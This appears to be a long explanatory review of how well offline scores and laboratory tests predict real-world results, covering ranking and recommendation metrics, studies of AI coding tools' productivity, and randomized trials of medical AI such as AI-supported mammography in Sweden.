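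Even with a long list of past releases, a company can underestimate how well its score works. Let S be a release's true effect on the offline score and Y its true effect on the online outcome. The company sees neither exactly, because the offline test has a limited number of tasks and the A/B test a limited number of users:

measured offline effect = S + e

measured online effect = Y + f

If the errors e and f are unrelated to each other and to the true effects, they do not change the covariance, which measures how far the two effects move together. But they do add to the variance, or spread, of each. The squared correlation of the measured effects is therefore

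measured R² = Cov(S, Y)² / [(Var S + Var e) × (Var Y + Var f)]

The true R² has the same numerator, but only Var S × Var Y below the line. Comparing the two gives

measured R² = [Var S / (Var S + Var e)] × [Var Y / (Var Y + Var f)] × true R²

Each bracket is a reliability, the share of the measured variation that is real. R² is the share of the variation in online effects that a straight-line prediction from the offline effects would explain.

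In Schultzberg's example, the true offline effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the offline test has a standard error of 1 point. The offline reliability is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The true online effects have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and the A/B test has a standard error of the same size, so the online reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will find

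0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A fairly strong relationship looks weak, and the A/B tests do more of the damage than the offline score.

A company that knows the size of its errors can subtract their variances before calculating R². Schultzberg simulated 200 releases with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation in both the offline scores and the online outcomes. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53, although a typical corrected estimate was still off by 0.17. The correction can also fail if the company calculates the offline score and the online outcome from the same user sessions, because their errors may then be correlated. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate for a true R² of 0.6 was 0.98.

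Noise of the size in Schultzberg's example would not explain the Booking.com result, because the example's measured R² of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of 0.49, well above the 0.26 at the top of Booking.com's interval. Each new model at Booking.com competed with one that had already succeeded, which probably left a narrow range of possible gains and may have contributed to the low correlation. The mix of classifiers and rankers in the 23 comparisons may also have contributed. Mixing can make the relationship look stronger or weaker than it is for either kind alone. When Schultzberg combined two kinds of simulated change, one with an R² of 0.72 and the other with 0.02, the combined R² was 0.27.

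### Where offline scores predicted the outcome

*How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of search rankings at Amazon. The study used interleaving, in which each shopper sees one list merged from both rankings, and counted the units shoppers bought. One ranking was clearly better in 101 of the pairs. The study then scored the rankings with 36 offline metrics on about two million stored searches.

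The best metrics predicted the online winner in 98 of the 101 clear pairs and in 9 of the other 13, where the online winner was uncertain. Several of the best were versions of normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for a purchased product nearer the top of the list. A product in position j counts for 1/log₂(1 + j), which is 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.33 in seventh.

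The choice of which outcome to credit mattered more than the formula. Metrics that used products' estimated purchase probabilities instead of actual purchases identified the winner in only 66% to 78% of the clear pairs. These metrics still found statistically significant offline differences between rankings slightly more often than the better metrics did, so a metric can be precise offline but predict sales poorly.

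Amazon's test was easier than Booking.com's in several ways. The best offline metrics counted purchases, which were also the online outcome. All the models did the same job. The metric only had to identify the best one, whereas Booking.com's analysis tested whether larger offline gains brought larger business gains.

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) deliberately varied the offline scores of a recommendation model at OTTO, a German online retailer. The model has a setting that shifts its emphasis between predicting what a shopper will click and what they will order. For two weeks in 2024, five random groups of shoppers each received recommendations made with a different setting, for a total of about 26.5 million impressions.

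The offline metric Recall@20 was the share of stored cases in which the model's top 20 items included the one the shopper clicked next. Order density, another offline metric, was the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. The table shows the estimated online change when an offline metric was 1% higher.

| Offline metric | Online outcome | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
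| Recall@20 | Clicks per impression | +0.90% (0.87 to 0.93) |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% (−0.37 to −0.04) |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% (0.33 to 2.19) |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% (0.56 to 0.97) |

Raising recall by 1% brought 0.9% more clicks, and each click was 0.2% less likely to lead to an order, so orders would rise by about 0.7%. OTTO could therefore sell more by favouring clicks, although the same strategy had reduced bookings at Booking.com in the similar-hotels case.

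The experiment is strong evidence about this setting on this model, but weaker evidence about offline metrics in general. It compared only five versions, however many shoppers took part. Changing the setting also moved recall and order density in opposite directions, so the data can't show what would happen if a new model improved one and left the other unchanged. Wilm and Normann suggest that companies without such a setting create one by blurring a model's predictions to different degrees. That would measure the loss from a worse model, which may differ from the gain from a better one.

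Advertising companies have found that an offline metric predicts online results better if it reflects how they use the prediction. An advertiser may bid for a space in proportion to the predicted chance of a click. Doubling every prediction would leave AUROC unchanged but double every bid. Yi, Chen and colleagues reported in *Predictive Model Performance* that Microsoft often saw large discrepancies between offline and online performance for ads on its Bing search engine. In *Offline Evaluation of Response Prediction in Online Advertising Auctions*, Chapelle tested an auction-specific metric at the advertising company Criteo and found that it tracked A/B results better than standard metrics did.

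How well offline gains predict online gains also depends on where the model sits in the system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compared offline metrics with revenue at two stages of choosing ads. The metrics were generally more closely related to revenue at the pre-ranking stage, which narrows a list of candidate ads, than at the matching stage, which assembles the list. Candidates can reach the list by several routes, so a better model on one route may hardly change which ads people see.

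### Delayed outcomes and systems that keep learning

An ordinary offline test can rank the options wrongly when an online service keeps learning after release. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) at the marketplace company Thumbtack studied programs that choose which phone notification to send to each user. The purchase or booking that the company wants may come weeks later, too late for the program to learn from, so developers must choose a quicker signal to train it on.

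The usual test uses a fixed batch of stored notifications to estimate how well one finished set of choices would have done. It does not measure how quickly the program would learn to make those choices. Suppose 20% of notifications lead to a click and 2% lead to a saved item, and both signals favour the same notification for each user. The test could rate the two signals as equal. But after 1,000 notifications, the program would have about 200 clicks or 20 saved items to learn from, so it would send poor notifications for longer if it learned from saved items.

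Lee and colleagues found such differences by replaying the stored log one event at a time. At each event, the program chooses a notification. If its choice matches the one in the log, it learns from the recorded response. Otherwise, it skips the event. With five notifications sent at random, only about one event in five is usable, so the results are noisy. The team showed the effect on artificial data, where they knew the right answer, and reproduced it on a public benchmark. Results from a real notification system were in the same direction, but the evidence was weak because the system had only five notifications. The replay is also an offline test, so developers can detect the problem with stored data if they use the data to simulate learning.

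A quick signal can also favour the wrong notification. In another artificial example, users with a stronger signal were more likely to produce the outcome the company wanted, with a correlation of 0.77. But the notification with the worst outcomes also inflated the signal most. A program that maximized the signal chose that notification and did 50% worse than random choice. Comparing the notifications' average signals with their average outcomes would have exposed the error, because the two rankings were exactly reversed.

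### Releasing changes without an A/B test

A company with a reliable record of past releases can use offline scores to decide some cases and save A/B tests for the rest. Schultzberg derives a rule for this. The company releases a change if its offline gain is large enough to keep the risk of no online benefit at or below 10%. It drops a change if the offline loss is large enough to keep the risk of discarding a useful one at or below 10%. It runs A/B tests on all other changes. The table applies the rule to the chatbot example.

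| True R² | Offline gain needed for release | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, more than half of the changes still need a test. The figures also assume that the company knows the relationship exactly and that the effects follow a bell curve.

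A biased grader can make the rule fail. Suppose the new chatbot gives good replies 65% of the time, up from 63%. The grader passes 90% of the old chatbot's good replies but only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because it scores the new style lower, and it wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either. The share of replies that pass then falls from 58.55% to 58.30%, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Testing more replies would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias. To find it, the company would need people to label samples from both versions.

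Schultzberg tried the full method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. The data covered 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was the share of people who clicked. The reliabilities were high, at 0.93 and 0.74, so noise could not have weakened the observed relationship much, yet the corrected R² was only 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to release a headline without a test, so it sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

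The choice of score probably explains much of this result, since a headline that leaves out the point can attract clicks because it is unclear. The Upworthy data show that the rule can avoid relying on an unsuitable score, but they don't fairly test whether a score designed to predict clicks would work.

If a company skips A/B tests for changes with large offline gains, it stops measuring the online effects of those changes. The rule may work at first and later fail without anyone noticing. If developers learn to satisfy the grader without helping customers, the harm will occur mainly among the untested changes. The company still tests changes with smaller gains, and those results may look normal.

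Schultzberg's remedy is the audit experiment, in which the company runs A/B tests on a random share of the changes it would otherwise release without one. Random selection makes the audited changes representative of the rest, which would not be true if staff audited only the changes they found suspicious. The tests can run alongside the release, so they need not delay it.

In a simulation with 150 proposed changes per period, the largest offline gains began to bring smaller online gains, instead of larger ones, in the seventh period. Without audits, 31% of the changes released after that had no benefit or did harm, about three times the promised limit. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of releases detected it in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. The audits also reduced the number of bad releases after the problem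 began from 59 to 23 per run.

Audits are also tests, so they reduce the number of tests that the rule saves. With an R² of 0.6, a company with 100 proposed changes would run about 80 ordinary A/B tests and five or six audits, so it would avoid only about 14 tests.

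## Do laboratory results for AI coding tools hold in working teams?

AI coding tools have usually raised developers' output at work, but by less than in the best-known laboratory test, and in one trial in early 2025 they slowed experienced developers down. Like a clinical alert, a coding assistant makes a suggestion and a person decides what to do with it. The developer can accept, edit or delete the proposed code. Researchers have tested these tools on set tasks, in randomized trials on real work and in company-wide rollouts. The tools improved quickly between studies, which makes the differences in results harder to explain.

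### From a set task to three companies

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Everyone could see the 12 automatic tests that the program had to pass, and faster programmers earned more. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a 55.8% reduction (95% interval 21% to 89%). Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

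The server did not have to handle real network traffic or fit into existing code, and no colleague had to approve it. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a later randomized trial inside a company, also used a set task and found that developers with AI were about 21% faster.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three experiments in which companies offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers for their ordinary work. It counts completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague often reviews before they are merged.

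| Company | Dates | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | +18% | 19 points |
| Electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined, 4,867 developers | | +26% | 10 points |

The interval for the combined estimate runs from about 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's result is statistically significant on its own. The percentages apply to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. The average gain across everyone with access was smaller, because many of them never tried it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the group with access signed up in the first two weeks. Including a second Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after large layoffs, lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

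The 55.8% is a reduction in time per task, while the 26% is an increase in tasks completed. A developer who needs 55.8% less time per task can finish 126% more tasks in the same hours, so the gain at work was about a fifth of the gain in the laboratory. But Copilot could have sped up coding equally in both settings. Suppose a developer spends a third of the week coding and the rest on design, reviews and meetings. If Copilot cuts the coding time by 55.8%, the whole job takes about 19% less time and output rises by about 23%.

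### Experienced developers on their own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, chose a harder setting for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). From February to June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

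The developers listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

The number of pull requests can rise merely because AI leads developers to split their work into smaller pieces. Fixing the tasks in advance avoids this problem. The sample was small, but the slowdown was similar across several analyses.

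Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more on prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew their projects very well.
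- The projects were large and complex.
- The suggestions were unreliable.
- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had.

The evidence for each cause is tentative because it relies on small subgroups and interviews. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal.

Projects with strict standards also require things that automatic tests don't check. METR (2026) asked project maintainers to judge AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The AI systems might have produced acceptable code if they had been able to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

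### Self-reported and measured speed

The developers in the early-2025 trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Outside experts were even further off: economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

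Self-reports can understate gains as well as overstate them. Participants in the 2022 laboratory test estimated that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. A company therefore can't correct its staff's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both estimates could be accurate if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that is of little use to the project.

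The value estimates may be too high as well. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of people invited by email responded, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

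### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February as changes in completion time:

- −18% for the returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%)
- −4% for the new developers (95% interval −15% to +9%)

A negative number here means that tasks took less time, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both estimates therefore suggest faster work with AI, but both intervals include zero, so neither estimate on its own establishes that AI helped. On the same scale, the first trial's result was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI.

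METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by declining. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

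Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and the other two take 10 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 36 hours to about 19, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of a trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

The trial data give this explanation some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks that developers held back were presumably even more favourable to AI.

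Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, leaving them out would again hide some of AI's benefit. Other problems could distort the result in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI.

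The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had not wanted to risk doing important or daunting tasks without AI. Some of the 19% slowdown could therefore be due to those tasks being left out. Microsoft had trouble keeping a comparison group even earlier. It ended its Copilot experiment ahead of schedule in April 2023 because developers in the control group were asking for access.

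### Company rollouts in 2026

Companies can avoid refusals by studying tools that staff adopt freely, but they must then account for differences between adopters and non-adopters. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which can edit files, run programs and fix errors with little supervision. The researchers used engineers who never adopted either tool to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without them. From January to April 2026, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

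The team repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, which suggests that adopters' output was not already growing faster than non-adopters'. But a busy project that started in January could still have affected both adoption and output. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so if it helped them, the 24% understates the total benefit of AI. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

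*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves from week to week. The engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it, for the same amount of coding time. Comparing engineers with themselves rules out lasting differences in skill as the explanation, but they may use Copilot most in weeks when their tasks suit it.

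In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal in the tenth month.

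Not all of this increase was due to AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. The team's main estimate is a gain of 46% by April 2026, after allowing for changes that affected everyone. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The team argues that these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with use.

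The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives developers a reason to split their work into more, smaller pull requests. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, but that measure would miss many faults.

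*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites figures that give more reason for concern about quality. They come from the analytics company Faros AI and cover 22,000 developers. The developers' individual gains lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. A merged pull request, like a well-written clinical note, is a process measure, and none of these studies measured what the extra code was worth to customers.

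### Do higher-scoring models get more work done?

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used an interruption in access to one model to separate the model's effect from differences among its users. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

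With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Neither change was statistically significant.

This share had little room to rise, because developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests. In a sample of 2,019, the developer who opened the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases, so a merge mainly shows that the developer was satisfied, not how long the work took or how difficult it was. Fable 5 users also named that model in only 27% of their pull requests after access returned, which would dilute any benefit.

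The number of pull requests merged per week is a better test because it has no upper limit. It rose by 2.4% after upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That interval rules out a large jump from a typical upgrade, but not smaller gains that compound. For example, five upgrades that each raised the number by 10% would together raise it by 61%.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks the older model could already do. If so, this is saturation, as at Booking.com. A stronger model might raise output more once developers trust it with harder work, but tasks showed no sign of getting harder in the weeks around each upgrade.

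### Did the setting or the tools change the results?

Four comparisons help to separate the two, because in each of them either the tool or the setting stayed roughly the same.

| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set task and Microsoft's first experiment | Copilot, 2022 to early 2023 | Work, developers and measure | 126% more tasks per hour; 27% more pull requests |
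| METR's two trials, returning developers | Developers and type of work | Tools, practice and pay | 19% more time; 18% less |
| Newer and older code in the company that He and colleagues studied | Company and tools | Age of the code | 44% more pull requests; 12% more |
| Hua's suspension study | Developers and projects | Model | No significant change in merge rate |

The drop in Copilot's measured benefit from the laboratory to Microsoft's offices was due to the setting and the measure, since the tool is unlikely to have become worse within a few months. There is more evidence that the setting matters from the company with the doubling goal, where AI raised output significantly more in code projects created since 2022 than in older ones. This fits the slowdown among METR's developers on large, mature projects. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not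 be the only reason.

METR's second trial complicates this explanation. Some of its new recruits worked on smaller and less mature projects, yet they gained less than the returning developers. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

The change among the returning developers is the best evidence that the tools improved. A rough calculation from the two published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. During 2025, open-source developers increasingly moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task. But the returning developers had also gained more practice with AI, and only 10 of the original 16 came back.

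He et al. could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing use either. They analyzed August 2025, a month with no model release, as if there had been one, and found an increase as large as those for the real releases. A company could separate the two effects by randomly assigning its developers to an older or a newer model. Fewer developers would probably refuse to take part than in a trial where one group has to work without AI.

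## How often do field trials confirm laboratory results?

In recent reviews, between 71% and 81% of randomized trials of medical AI succeeded on their main measure. Far fewer trials measured whether patients lived longer or recovered better. The reviews don't compare each trial with the same tool's laboratory results, so the share of tools that perform as well in the field is unknown. Good laboratory results can carry over to the field. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers, with no more false alarms and a much smaller workload reading scans.

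### Counting the trials

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. The main result favoured AI in 70 of them. In 65 of those, the tool did better than the comparison. The other five were designed only to show that it was no worse, and they did.

Two newer reviews found slightly lower shares of positive trials. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) covered 54 trials from all areas of medicine, including many of chatbots and health apps. Forty were positive, nine found no difference, four were mixed and one favoured the comparison group. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) covered 31 trials, of which 22 were positive.

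The evidence is weaker in primary care. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found only ten studies of AI that clinicians used with real patients, six of them randomized.

| Review | Randomized trials | Favourable main result | Trials that measured patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 86 | 81% | 15 on symptoms or behaviour |
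| Ceccarelli and colleagues | 54 | 74% | Not separated from diagnostic accuracy |
| Ong and colleagues | 31 | 71% | 3 on death, new vascular events or recurrence |
| Jain and colleagues | 6 | Mixed | 2, neither with a proven benefit |

The reviewers used different criteria and covered different fields, so the lower shares in the newer reviews don't show that AI is doing worse. The rows also can't be added together, because some trials probably appear in more than one review.

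Most of the trials were small and local. In the review by Han and colleagues, 63% took place at a single site, and the median trial had 359 patients. Heart trials were somewhat broader, with 58% at more than one site and a median of 455 patients. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes of Artificial Intelligence-Based* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 trials of digital health tools, some without a comparison group. It classed 29% as multicentre and found that about a third measured quality of life and only 11% measured costs.

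Neither of the two primary-care trials that measured patients' health showed a clear benefit. One tool summarized the records of children with asthma and predicted their risk of an attack. Attacks occurred in 12% of the children whose clinicians had the tool and 15% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a trial of 184 children. The other tool advised physiotherapists by finding similar past patients. About 60% of the patients whose physiotherapists had the tool improved by a clinically important amount in daily functioning, compared with 70% of those who had usual care. The physiotherapists made little use of the tool, mainly to support what they already did, so its advice may not have caused the worse result.

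Jain and colleagues included only studies published by the end of 2025, so they missed the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which also found no clear benefit. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 11 studies. Only five of those studies measured effects on patients, and the improvements were mainly in well-defined conditions with established diagnosis and treatment.

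### Why most trials can succeed without much proven benefit

A trial counts as a success if the tool improves whatever outcome the trial's designers chose to measure. The best example is colonoscopy software that points out possible growths on the video. Han and colleagues cite a review of 21 trials in which the software helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase detection of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer. Most trials of this software would count as successes, though patients may have gained little from having more small polyps removed.

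Researchers running small trials tend to use such measures because serious outcomes are too rare. If a trial used the tool for half of its 360 patients, a complication that affects 2% of patients would occur about four times in the comparison group. Even if the tool prevented every case, the difference would not be statistically significant.

The choice of measure can't fully explain the favourable results. In the review by Han and colleagues, trials that measured diagnostic performance were favourable less often (35 of 46) than the rest (35 of 40). But many of the rest measured intermediate outcomes, such as how long blood sugar stayed in the target range. All six heart trials that measured how long a procedure or examination took found that AI shortened it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, concludes that these systems clearly change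 what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change patient outcomes.

Unpublished trials probably make the success rate look higher than it is. Han and colleagues mention a search that found 627 registered trials of AI, only nine of which could be readily matched to a publication. Many of the others were probably still running, but some may have failed. Of the 34 American devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to a registered trial, only 12 had results in a peer-reviewed journal. Developers are also unlikely to pay for a trial of a tool that did badly on stored data, so the success rate among trials is a poor guide to how the thousands of models that never reached one would perform.

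The design of a trial can also favour the tool. Twelve of the 54 trials in the review by Ceccarelli and colleagues compared AI with no treatment or a waiting list, which are easier to beat than good ordinary care. Ong and colleagues rated only seven of the 31 trials they reviewed at low risk of bias, partly because staff and patients usually knew who had the AI.

A count of trials gives a study of 27 people the same weight as a study of a million. The largest heart trial, a British test of stethoscopes with built-in AI, included 1.55 million patients, 92% of all patients in the review. It found no significant increase in new diagnoses of heart failure. The rate was 6% lower with the stethoscopes (95% interval from 14% lower to 2% higher).

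Against all this, the three heart trials with the most serious outcomes each found a benefit:

- In Taiwan, a system that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and alerted staff to vulnerable patients reduced the risk of death within 90 days by 17% (95% interval 1% to 30%).
- In China, decision support for stroke patients reduced strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths over three months by 26% (7% to 42%).
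- In a trial of treatment for an irregular heartbeat, software that guided doctors to the tissue to destroy reduced recurrence within a year by about 70%.

Three successes are too few to estimate how often medical AI improves health, but they show that it can.

### Mammography in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image, but the radiologists still made the decisions.

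The researchers randomly assigned women to one arrangement or the other between April 2021 and December 2022, then followed them for two years so they could count interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive, and some are tumours the radiologists missed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
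| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The numbers of cancers found at screening, calculated from the sensitivities and the interval cancers, match the 29% increase in detection given in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. Sensitivity was higher with AI at every level of breast density. In the densest breasts, where tumours are hardest to see, it was 71% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

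The reading workload fell by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1, so roughly nine in ten mammograms were read by only one radiologist.

The evidence on interval cancers is less conclusive. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if the upper end of this interval was no more than a 20% increase, so it passed narrowly. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. There were also fewer large and aggressive interval cancers with AI, but the counts were small and the researchers reported them only descriptively.

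The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra tumours would probably have been found at the next screening, and others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Sensitivity rises in either case, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%, more than two-thirds of the total increase.

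The kinds of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. According to Lund University, most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity did not rise for tumours still confined to the milk ducts, which are more likely to be harmless. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

The value of these results depends on why a region buys the software. If it is short of radiologists, the results meet its need, because the same staff can screen many more women with no sign of worse care. If it hopes to reduce deaths from breast cancer, the evidence is promising but incomplete. Either way, it has to weigh the reading time saved against the cost of the software and of treating the extra cancers.

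The trial's results were consistent with earlier evidence, which, according to Gommers and colleagues, indicated that AI could find more cancers and reduce reading. They considered AI's effect on interval cancers unknown. Tests on stored mammograms could not have shown whether a busy radiologist would trust the software's marks or become less careful after a low score. The trial's sensitivity measures radiologists and software together, so it is not directly comparable with a laboratory score for the software alone.

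In early 2026, this was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Results may differ in countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to eliminate.

### Accuracy that carried over without proof of benefit

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, developed Sepsis Watch to give early warning of sepsis. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency visits to Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at the four sites. By contrast, the first Epic Sepsis Model had performed far below its maker's figures at an outside hospital.

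These results show that a sepsis model can stay accurate in another health system. But the visits were from 2020 and 2021, and the study does not report effects on treatment or survival, so it is an external validation rather than a field trial. As with the second Epic model, the many emergency patients with minor problems probably raised the AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so staff would still have to deal with many false alarms.

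*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) put into live use to estimate surgical patients' risk of dying in hospital. Its AUROC was 0.925 on stored data and 0.874 in live use. The model therefore lost 12% of its margin above 0.5, the level expected from chance, which is close to the median loss in external validations of heart disease models.

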